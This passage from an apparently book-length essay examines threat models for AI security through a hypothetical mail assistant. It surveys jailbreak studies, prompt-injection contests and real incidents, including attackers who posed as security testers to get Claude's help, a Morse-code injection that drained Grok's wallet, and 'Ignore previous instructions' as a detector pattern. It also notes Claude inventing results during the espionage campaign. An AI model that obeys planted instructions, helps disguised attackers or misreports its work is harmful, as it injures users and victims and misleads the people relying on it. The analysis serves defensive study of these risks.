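| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a particular kind of content | Spam, or malicious software that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to change an input without any visible difference, and couldn't find a convincing one. Many attackers would benefit from being less noticeable, but if a tiny change doesn't work, they can make a larger one or start from a different input.

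In the boxing example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid for it. The video site runs a classifier that recognises copies and shuts them down. The pirate has to start with this match, because it's the one his viewers want, and he has to keep it watchable. But he doesn't need to hide his changes, because his viewers also want the stream to stay up. Real pirates crop the picture, surround it with a large background or film a television screen. These alterations can change most pixels by far more than the usual tests allow, so a good score on those tests is very weak evidence that the classifier will catch pirates. A more useful test would include cropped, bordered and refilmed matches, plus some kinds of alteration that the developers had not used in training.

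Researchers often justified work on adversarial examples by describing an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants cars to crash at a junction does not need to be subtle. He can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier. Self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down and some junctions lack a sign they should have. The important test is whether the car can cross such a junction safely. A classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads more ordinary signs might make the car more dangerous.

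The usual rules also leave out an attacker who submits unmodified pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Defences that reduce accuracy on unmodified pictures, as those on RobustBench usually do, make this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried two crude attacks on the handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes. Nobody had yet broken that network with changes within the size limit used in its training. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background and left the digit easy to read, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle fooled the network in a median of six tries and required no knowledge of how it worked.

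### Small changes as a test problem

One reply is that small changes were meant as a toy problem, not as a description of an attacker. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce the standard measure for that purpose. Because a small enough change leaves a picture's label correct, researchers can score millions of altered pictures without having anyone check them. Goodfellow and his colleagues hoped that a method that solved the toy problem would also help with harder ones.

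Goodfellow also disagreed with his co-authors about the test set attack, and the paper prints his view separately. He thinks a classifier's total number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them. One early attack computes a single altered version of each picture, and most undefended models get that version wrong. Such pictures are a tiny share of all possible pictures, but an attacker can produce them at will. He also thinks developers should estimate how often an attacker will be present instead of assuming that one always or never will be. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, one defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

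By 2018 the hope that solutions would carry over had mostly failed. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best defences were trained directly on the standard measure and did not seem to resist other kinds of attack. The measure was also harder to use than it looked, because researchers could only approximate it by searching for attacks. Later work showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported.

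The toy problem has still been useful to science. Its precise rules allowed Athalye and colleagues to show where defences had failed, and made certificates such as randomised smoothing possible. Rando and colleagues want similarly narrow problems for language models. Gilmer and colleagues don't object to this work if researchers present it as a contribution to machine learning, but they criticise papers that claim to make real systems safer without specifying who would attack those systems or how.

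### Too narrow a set of attacks

Testers of language models make a similar mistake when they rely on a fixed list of attacks. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, a simple text classifier reduces the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark to 8 percent. Its attacks come from templates with telltale phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, that seldom appear in legitimate email. Contestants in LLMail-Inject often disguised their attacks as normal business messages, and text classifiers caught only 60 to 68 percent of the contest's attacks.

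The narrow list can also lead an operator to choose the wrong defence. In the same contest, a language model that the organisers had told to look for planted instructions caught 99.4 percent of attacks, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to succeed against it as against the text classifiers. An operator who had tested only on templates would have seen little reason to use the more expensive defence. In the contest's second phase, the organisers widened their set of attacks by blocking earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them, which forced contestants to find new ideas.

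A narrow set can still be the right one. Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier study in which researchers built a filter to cope with spammers' misspellings of the words that filters looked for. A determined spammer could still have beaten it, but misspelling was a common trick at the time, so the filter was worth having. If attackers choose their messages in advance and never react to the defence, those messages are an ordinary distribution that a defender can sample and train on. The operator then needs evidence that attackers do behave this way, and shouldn't assume that a filter which stops this year's spam will still work if spammers adapt.

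### Too strong an attacker for the decision

Testers can also err by giving an attacker powers that real attackers will never have. The usual example is full access to the weights of a model that stays on its developer's servers. Biggio and Roli recommend testing with full knowledge because it gives an upper limit on the damage an attack could do. That limit is useful when it is low, because a policy that withstands a competent attacker who has its weights should also withstand one who doesn't, as long as both may make the same changes. But if the policy fails, the operator still doesn't know how it would do against the attackers it will face.

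Suppose she has to choose between two models. With access to the weights, her testers break model C in 90 percent of scenarios and model D in 60 percent. When they can only send emails and must stop after 20 attempts, they break C in 3 percent and D in 8 percent. If the weights stay secret and her testers attack about as well as real thieves do, C is the better choice, even though D does better against the stronger attacker.

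Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to post intimate pictures of another person on social media and has to get them past an automatic filter. The site may ban him the first time the filter catches him, so he can't learn about the filter from thousands of trial uploads. Other users can report a picture that gets through. A filter that an all-knowing attacker could easily defeat may therefore still be worth running. Gilmer and colleagues also warn that concentrating on such an attacker can distract developers from simple attacks that are much more likely, such as random alterations.

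The main objection is that the weights may not stay secret, because an employee could leak them or a thief could steal them. Even if they do stay secret, that may not help much, as Biggio and colleagues found with PDF classifiers. A vendor's claim that its model resists attack also has to hold for customers whose attackers the vendor can't predict, which is a reason to test the model against a strong attacker, including one with a lot of computing power. The operator has a narrower question to answer, so she could choose between models by their results against email-only attackers, and use the results against attackers with full access to estimate how much worse the model would do after a leak.

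### Testing the model when the attacker faces a system

The mail assistant's model is one part of a system that also contains a filter, customer accounts, a log and perhaps a limit on how many messages a stranger may send. Testing the model alone can overstate the danger, because other parts of the system may block an attack that works on the model. In the LLMail-Inject contest, about 29,000 distinct messages made the model call the send-mail tool correctly, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences.

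The operator can't correct for this by testing the model and the filter separately and multiplying the attack's success rates. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that messages the defences detected triggered the tool much more often than messages they missed. The wording that worked best on the model apparently tended to make the attack easier to detect, so multiplying the two rates would overestimate how often an attack gets past both. If the filter were itself a language model with the same weaknesses, a message that worked on one would be more likely to work on the other, and multiplying could underestimate how often attacks succeed.

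Testing the model alone can also understate the danger, because an attacker may not need to break any of the model's rules. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening something harmful. The criminal may ask the model for an email that mentions only an approaching deadline and an attachment with the details. The text is harmless, and the malicious content is in the attachment, which the criminal never shows to the model. A developer could prevent this only by stopping the model from writing any email like that, which would make it useless for honest office work.

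So they think the main defences against misuse must be outside the model. For phishing, these include lists of known malicious web addresses and software that scans incoming mail. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also review what each account has done. This is easier than judging one request at a time, because a reviewer can look at hundreds of requests together and may already know that an attack has taken place. The company can then close the account, and the threat of closure may deter others.

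Narayanan and Kapoor also want testers to measure marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. If a criminal can write a convincing email himself or get one from another model, a refusal by this model changes little, just as a robust stop sign classifier does little against someone who knocks the sign down.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two approaches to safety. Safety engineers traditionally take the "downstream" approach, assessing a system where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on the safety of large language models is more often "upstream". It considers matters that don't depend on any one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

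The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He agreed with several of their points but objected to ruling out, in general, safeguards in either the model or the system around it. Some safeguards make most sense in one and some in the other, and he thinks developers have to decide case by case.

Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded some of this. They wrote mainly about misuse and said their argument applies less strongly to other problems, including prompt injection. The mail assistant's main weakness therefore falls largely outside their argument. A model that was better at ignoring planted instructions would be safer in almost any system. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that a model should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, because it is harmful however it is used.

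When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer, where no company can log their use or close their account. This removes account monitoring, one of the defences outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They suggest that whether the weights are published may not matter much for safety, since the defences have to be outside the model anyway. They also acknowledge that monitoring is a notable advantage of keeping a model closed, and they want open and closed models compared separately for each kind of misuse.

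A developer can't test every system that its customers will build. Testing the model on its own takes less work, and the results can help each customer decide how much protection to add. But the developer, or an operator who has read the developer's report, would be wrong to treat the model's score as the risk of the finished product.

### Counting answers that are no use to the attacker

A tester may also count a success that gives the attacker nothing, since someone who wants working instructions gains little from wrong ones. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when somebody jailbreaks it. They define the loss as:

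jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The "before" accuracy is the original model's, without any training or instruction to refuse. The "after" accuracy counts only questions the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't affect it.

It is hard to judge whether weapon instructions are correct, so Nikolić and colleagues used questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. They also reworded harmless arithmetic so that a model's existing safety training would make it refuse, for example by asking it to add up bombs. To check that odd wording wasn't causing any errors, they compared the results with those for the same problems about unicorns.

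A version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters normally solved 93.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR, a jailbreak in which another language model keeps rewording the request until it gets through, reduced that accuracy by as much as 91 percent (a loss called the jailbreak tax), so that fewer than one in ten of the model's answers were right. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate didn't show whether its tax was high or low. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99 percent of the reworded arithmetic problems, but jailbreaks reduced its accuracy on those problems by up to 26 percent.

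How much accuracy a model loses when jailbroken depends heavily on the model, so these results don't show that tests which count every answer exaggerate the danger for every model. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 percent when set to think for as long as possible. Most of these jailbreaks disguise the request in a code. Weaker models often failed to decode it, so they couldn't answer the question properly, while stronger models could decode it and still had enough capacity left to answer.

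Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference. PAIR and a similar attack, which use a language model to rewrite the question, were the most damaging in Nikolić and colleagues' experiments, and Zhu and colleagues tested no attacks of this kind. They also tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as an attacker who cares about the answer might.

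Such an attacker would also choose a jailbreak that barely reduces the model's accuracy, so the best jailbreak available to him matters more than the average over many. In the earlier study, showing the model many examples of forbidden questions with answers reduced its accuracy only slightly, but this worked less than 20 percent of the time on biology questions. Retraining the model to answer also reduced accuracy only slightly, but an attacker can do that only if he has the weights or the developer offers retraining as a service. Zhu and colleagues found an attack without these drawbacks. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that needs only black-box access, got 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful biology requests past the filter that Anthropic uses on its stronger models. Those models lost less than 5 percent of their accuracy. Versions of the attack that evaded the filter better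 did not reduce accuracy more than the others.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise that developers arguing a model is safe to release should not assume a jailbreak will make it much less useful. They acknowledge that they studied only Claude models, that most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters, and that harmless questions may be a poor substitute for harmful ones. The loss of usefulness may also be larger on long tasks. It was greater on questions that need much reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, it averaged 40 percent for a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training.

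Useless answers are still worth counting, because they are easy to count and each one shows that a refusal the developer relied on can fail. Felten's argument for taking harmless failures seriously also applies. A jailbreak that gets nonsense from this year's model may get a correct answer from next year's.

The mail assistant's operator could keep two records for the same reason. At most levels of the LLMail-Inject contest, an attack succeeded if the assistant sent the word "confirmation" to a fixed address, which would be worth nothing to a thief. At the hardest level, the attack had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send that. The operator could count every message the assistant sends without permission to find out where it is weak. She could separately record what each recipient learned to estimate how much an attack would harm her customers.

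## What real attackers do

A threat model is a guess until someone checks it against what attackers have done. The evidence is patchy because victims and developers publish only some of what they see. In most published cases, though, the attacker's method was cruder and took less effort than the searches researchers run.

### Blurred logos and missing names

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that criminals rarely use the gradient-based searches that researchers run on image classifiers. The team searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Then they asked a security company whether its analysts came across such attacks.

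The company uses a group of image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which imitate well-known sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system examined hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the name or the logo. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades against software that reads text from images.

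Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't be certain how these pages were made. Their method was also more likely to find crude tricks. The analysts saw only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so they never saw any that fooled it completely. The researchers also chose the 100 by eye, so they could have missed changes too small to notice. The study is good evidence that simple tricks cause problems for a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses subtle ones.

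They also describe Facebook's four layers of defence against spam. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's. Only the fourth judges the content of the post. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him, and the same post may get him banned one day and merely delayed by a puzzle the next. In many research papers, the attacker sends a classifier thousands of versions of a post and watches which ones it accepts. An attack that needs so many rapid queries would probably fail at Facebook's first layer, however well it worked on the classifier.

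A contest in 2021 showed how hard it is to measure the effort an attack takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team used 9,982, but query count, the usual measure, leaves out the time people spend. The winners were two specialists who finished on the 42nd day, while the fourth team had probably automated its queries and spent little time on them. One person took third place with 608 queries in 12 days. Elapsed time isn't a good measure either, because the winners spent part of their 42 days waiting to see how others did. Automation takes less effort when queries are free, but expertise matters more when a provider blocks people after a few failures.

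Researchers had paid little attention to such differences. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending learned models, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63 percent used images and only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. A fifth of the papers included experiments on real systems, and 27 percent didn't mention economics.

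Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include costs. A tester would estimate how probable an attack is by comparing the attacker's likely gain with his expenses, then weigh that probability and the potential damage against the cost of a defence. They accept that researchers should also study attackers who can break anything, but they think it reasonable for a company to deal with common threats first.

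### Whether a robust model pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned this reasoning into a formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy it would lose if its developer made it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary mistake costs *m*, and a mistake on an attacker's input costs *h*. The formula assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. The two models are equally costly when:

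*m*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *hp* = *m*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *hp*(1 − *A* + *z*)

The left side is the ordinary model's expected cost per input and the right side is the robust model's. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the equation reduces to *z* = *A* × *p*. For a model that is 95 percent accurate and receives 1 percent of its inputs from attackers, *z* is 0.95 points. The robust model is therefore worth having only if it is at least 94.05 percent accurate, even before counting the extra cost of training it. Most of the defended image classifiers on RobustBench lose far more than 0.95 points of accuracy.

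The result is very different if a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. Solving the same equation for *z*, the permitted loss, then gives almost 48 points, so even a very poor robust model would be the better choice. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the damage can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. But if only 1 input in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the permitted loss falls back to about 0.94 points, even when attacks do 100 times as much damage.

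So their advice depends on how often attacks happen and how much they cost, and they mostly estimated both by judgement. They rated attacks that require full knowledge of the model as impractical, because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, a criminal who can get into a hospital's network to alter a scan imperceptibly could just change the patient's record. They considered attacks with partial or no knowledge realistic, but they cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time. Biggio and colleagues' attacker used a substitute model and did much better against PDF classifiers, so the success rate depends on the system. In the version published at the AIES conference in 2025, Raff and colleagues added that their ratings describe an average company and may not fit a particular one.

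They recommend cheaper measures that make an attack harder without changing the model:

- A company can demand a credit card or a security key before anyone may use the model.
- It can add written rules that are hard to get around.
- It can retrain the model every few months, so that old attacks stop working.
- It can have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions, which limits how common undetected attacks could be.

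In one of their eight case studies, Raff and colleagues describe thieves who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The researchers would have required people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key. A more robust face-recognition model would have been a roundabout solution.

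They left out attacks that people carried out by hand, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. The omission matters more now than in 2023, because people can attack a language model by hand in plain English.

Raff and colleagues do think that governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' software should make robustness a priority. They also recommend it after thieves have stolen a company's data, and for products that attackers can take apart at home. Researchers extracted a list of trusted text from one such product, the antivirus program Cylance, and found that adding such text to malware made the program judge the malware harmless. For everyone else, Raff and colleagues call robustness a long-term task, because a company that improves only its ordinary security will eventually leave the model as the easiest target.

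### Criminals who persuade the model

Language models have since given attackers a new reason to deal with learned policies, because attackers can use the models to carry out attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

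The attackers first had to get past Claude's training to refuse such work. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, mostly with freely available hacking tools. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its reports.

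The attackers persuaded the model to help them and exploited ordinary software flaws in their victims' systems. Nothing in the account suggests that they used an optimised string of gibberish or computed anything from the model's weights, which they didn't have. Anthropic is reporting on its own product and can see only what people do with Claude, but the account isn't flattering to its safeguards.

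In October 2026, Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* reported a similar case. The security firm Straiker said that criminals had directed AI agents at more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. They reportedly told the models that they were an authorised testing team, and switched to existing attack code when a model refused. Nobody has independently verified the findings for all the alleged targets. If the account is right, the refusals did little to hinder the criminals, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about marginal risk would predict.

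Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that more closely resembles laboratory attacks. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When a product detected a tool, the agents rebuilt and retested it until nothing flagged it. The group then used its tools against more than 20 organisations, stealing mailboxes and the designs of a vision system for drones. This was a fully adaptive attack run by software. The products may have relied more on fixed signatures than on learned classifiers, but the same loop works against either.

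Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, described in the same report, took a simpler approach. They downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. They used these to enter companies' systems, then stole data and demanded payment. One affiliate reached the data of about 200 firms by breaking into a single software supplier.

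### Instructions planted for agents

In all of these cases, criminals used the model as a tool. The mail assistant's operator worries more about attacks on the assistant itself, and there is less evidence about those.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that in early 2026, Google researchers searched an archive of the public web, which collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for hidden instructions to AI agents. They found pranks, such as telling an agent to tweet like a bird, and many attempts to improve a site's standing in AI summaries. Some pages contained instructions to delete the user's files. A few contained attempts to steal data, which were cruder than the attempts to manipulate search results. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers as saying they mostly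 found people experimenting or playing pranks, who did not use the advanced methods in recent research. Malicious examples rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

The security company Forcepoint published similar findings in the same week. One page gave agents full instructions for making a PayPal payment, and another tried to steer them to a donation link. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggested that somebody was distributing tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Both examined web pages, so their findings don't show how many agents followed the planted instructions.

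Another security company, Zscaler, documented two campaigns with a clearer criminal purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that one site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers first raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them.

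A theft in May 2026 shows that a prompt injection can succeed against a deployed agent. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте*, a news report in Russian, describes how it worked:

1. Bankr, a service that moves cryptocurrency on command, automatically creates a wallet for every account on X that interacts with it. It had created one for Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. The thief noticed that this wallet held a membership token that allowed larger powers of transfer.
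2. He posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and repeated it in a public reply, as a command addressed to Bankr's bot.
3. The bot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion tokens, worth about $200,000, to the thief.

Bankr's developer said that 80 percent of the money had been returned. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers hadn't carried the rule over to the latest one. One line of ordinary software would have stopped the thief. He needed an ingenious disguise and some knowledge of how the two systems were connected, but he didn't have to defeat a model trained to resist him.

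Some attackers aren't criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company sent AI agents prompts asking for their operating instructions and for data from the computers they ran on. Alibaba Cloud called this an anti-abuse measure and said in December 2026 that it would stop. An operator whose threat model included only thieves would not have considered a large supplier with a plausible excuse.

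Official bodies have said less about real incidents than companies have. In November 2026 India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attacks were abusing trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). Abusing trusted procedures is an old kind of fraud that doesn't require attacking a learned policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has been more worried about the models themselves, but David C's warning of a wave of prompt injections was a forecast.

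The next table sorts these cases by method. It also includes four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

| Case | How the attacker got through | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Persuaded the model, then used ordinary flaws in victims' systems | A handful of successful break-ins |
| Malware rebuilt until undetected | Automated repetition | Theft from governments and drone makers |
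| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Stolen passwords and ordinary flaws | Theft and extortion |
| Latin American banks | Persuaded the models, or used ready-made code | Reported theft, not fully verified |
| Grok's wallet | Disguised an instruction and exploited a missing software rule | About $200,000 taken, most of it returned |
| Instructions on web pages | Hidden text, often from shared templates | Live attempts, with unknown success |
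| Payments at Indian firms | Abused trusted procedures | Unauthorised payments |
| Four research teams | Attacked deployed agents, including a browser agent | Demonstrations only |

### From rarely seen to rarely needed

None of the attackers who did harm is known to have computed a gradient, and only the espionage group with the malware is known to have run an automated search. Most operators may still need to test for attacks that use these methods.

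The best support for this view is that attackers have limited resources too. They want money or secrets, and using a password left in an app is easier than spending a month researching a model. The published cases consist mostly of lies, stolen passwords and copied templates, and even these probably overstate how inventive attackers are. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them for being notable and new, while Forcepoint, Zscaler and Straiker all sell security products and benefit from alarming discoveries.

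Simple defences also work well against attackers like these. A filter that recognises common templates would stop many of the instructions on web pages, although a determined contestant in LLMail-Inject would have got past it. The rule that Bankr's bot lacked is an even better example, because it would have worked however cleverly the thief disguised his message.

But people can only count the attacks they notice. Google searched for known kinds of attack, and Forcepoint's system looked for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", so both could have missed a planted note that read like normal business correspondence. Neither searched private email. If a thief gets the mail assistant to forward a bank statement, the log shows one more sent message, and the customer may never connect it with the money she loses later. Victims who find out have little reason to publicise the attack.

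Attackers may also change their methods as defenders improve. Raff and colleagues predict this, since they argue that the model is safe for now because other things are easier to attack. Criminals may already be changing their methods. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they are developing tools for planting instructions that agents will follow.

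Agents have also become more worthwhile targets. Few of the models in Apruzzese and colleagues' study could do more than label an input, and fooling one could at most keep a phishing page online a little longer. An agent that can pay bills is itself worth attacking. A Forcepoint researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* likewise describes an AI that only summarises pages as low-risk. Evidence from 2022 is therefore a poor guide to how often people will attack the mail assistant.

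AI may do the most to weaken the argument from cost. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. About 84 percent had used Claude to help them evade defences. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample also may not represent attackers in general, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware.

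Suppose a specialist needs two weeks, at a cost of $5,000, to develop a message that defeats the mail assistant, and each customer he robs brings in $40. He has to rob 125 customers to break even, and the operator may block him first. If a language model can find an equally good message for $50, he profits after robbing two. But the lower cost matters only if it makes attacking the assistant more profitable than ordinary phishing.

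On balance, the evidence justifies dropping some tests but not worst-case testing as a whole. An operator whose model's weights are secret can reasonably give gradient attacks a low priority. But the espionage group that posed as security testers and the thief who used Morse code were both looking for an input that would make a policy fail. Testers can imitate them with patient people and with language models that reword a message after each refusal. These attacks broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested, and they are becoming cheaper. The evidence also supports spending on limits in ordinary software before spending on a more robust model.

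### Observations that would decide the question

Investigators could record how each intruder got in to learn whether attackers are shifting to the model. They would need to compare companies that have fixed their ordinary weaknesses with similar companies that haven't, where both run agents with the same powers. If attackers move to whatever is easiest, they should get in through the agent more often at the well-defended companies. If they rarely get in that way at either group of companies, even after several years, Raff and colleagues' advice will look sound for most businesses.

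The operator can also learn from what attackers do after a filter stops them. She could group blocked messages that seem to come from one source and check whether the sender changes each message in response to the last block. If most senders give up or repeat themselves, a filter trained on last month's attacks will keep working. If the filter catches a smaller share of new attacks each month, the senders are adapting and she needs adaptive tests.

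She also needs to know how many attacks she is missing, but if attacks are rare, she would learn little from the random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend. She would do better to check the messages that came just before the assistant sent or deleted something the customer hadn't asked for.

She could also set up decoy mailboxes containing false bank details and let the assistant manage them. Nobody would have a legitimate reason to use those details, so any attempt to use them would reveal a theft that her filter had missed. The decoys would have to look like real customers' mailboxes, and their addresses would have to appear where thieves find them. Otherwise, she could conclude nothing from the details going unused.

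## Worst-case standards when there is no outside attacker

Decoy mailboxes can reveal a thief, but the mail assistant could also destroy a customer's records with no thief involved. Some AI safety researchers argue that a powerful enough policy must meet a worst-case standard even if nobody attacks it. Their critics think this borrows a habit from computer security that doesn't suit training a policy to have good aims.

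### Actions that nobody can undo

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), made the case in 2018. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Some single actions cause damage that nobody can repair.
2. A policy in use will meet situations unlike those in its tests, and it will meet so many that even a very rare failure will eventually happen.
3. A good average on the test inputs doesn't limit how badly the policy may behave in those situations.
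4. So a policy that can take such actions must never behave too badly, whatever input it meets.

The first premise depends on the policy's powers. An agent with access to a company's only backups can do something irreparable, unlike a Go program. The conclusion also depends on what counts as behaving "too badly", because no policy could avoid every mistake. Christiano proposes a minimum standard, which he calls acceptable behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives Christiano's two conditions for this standard. First, developers can be satisfied with a policy that always behaves acceptably and also does well on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard task much harder.

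This definition allows honest mistakes and doing nothing useful. The mail assistant may write a clumsy reply or leave a message unanswered, but it must never permanently delete records that the customer wanted to keep. The operator would measure the assistant's usefulness as an average, but would decide whether it is acceptable by looking at its worst-case behavior.

Christiano narrows the standard further by separating benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the policy is merely incompetent, as when the assistant can't open a strange attachment. In a malign failure, it uses its intelligence to do something harmful, such as working out how to hide a deletion from the customer. He cares most about malign failures and thinks they are easier to rule out, though he admits the line between the two is not always clear. For example, a policy that is slightly wrong about what a person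 wants, and then searches hard for the best way to satisfy its guess, could turn a small error into a lot of harm.

### Low stakes and high stakes

The argument gives no reason to use a worst-case standard when every mistake can be repaired. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the policy. When the inputs change, the policy may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up. Ziegler and colleagues used the same distinction between low and high stakes, and built their injury filter as practice for high-stakes cases.

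Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, including everything that follows from it. Let *k* be the delay, counted in decisions, before the policy has learned from a given decision, and let *T* be the total number of decisions. The policy's total shortfall, compared with a policy that always did what people wanted, should stay within a constant multiple of:

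ρ × *k* × √*T*

Suppose the mail assistant's operator treats each day's mail as one decision. A bad day can cost at most $1,000, and she retrains the assistant every night, so *k* is 1. If the constant is also 1, the formula allows a shortfall of $20,000 over 400 days, or $50 a day. Over 10,000 days, it allows $100,000, or $10 a day. But if one bad day could cost $50 million, the formula would allow a shortfall of $1 billion over 400 days, which would make the guarantee worthless.

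Christiano justifies the formula by writing the total shortfall as an exact sum of terms, one for each decision. Each term is the difference between the best decision and the actual one, assuming the policy behaves well from then on. By standard results on learning from a stream of data, this sum grows at most in proportion to √*T* if the training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so Christiano can't prove the bound for them. He expects something similar to hold because the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with it.

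Low stakes for each decision don't guarantee safety overall. Christiano describes a world in which any big change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still make that world much worse if people couldn't understand what each step was for. The bound also assumes that developers can measure how good each decision was, which is a hard problem.

An operator can often reduce the harm from a policy's mistakes without improving the policy. If ordinary software keeps every deleted file for 30 days, a wrong deletion can be undone, as long as someone notices in time and the assistant can't erase the saved copies. Nobody can reliably recall a sent email, but a short delay before sending would give the customer a chance to object.

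### Whether anyone could know

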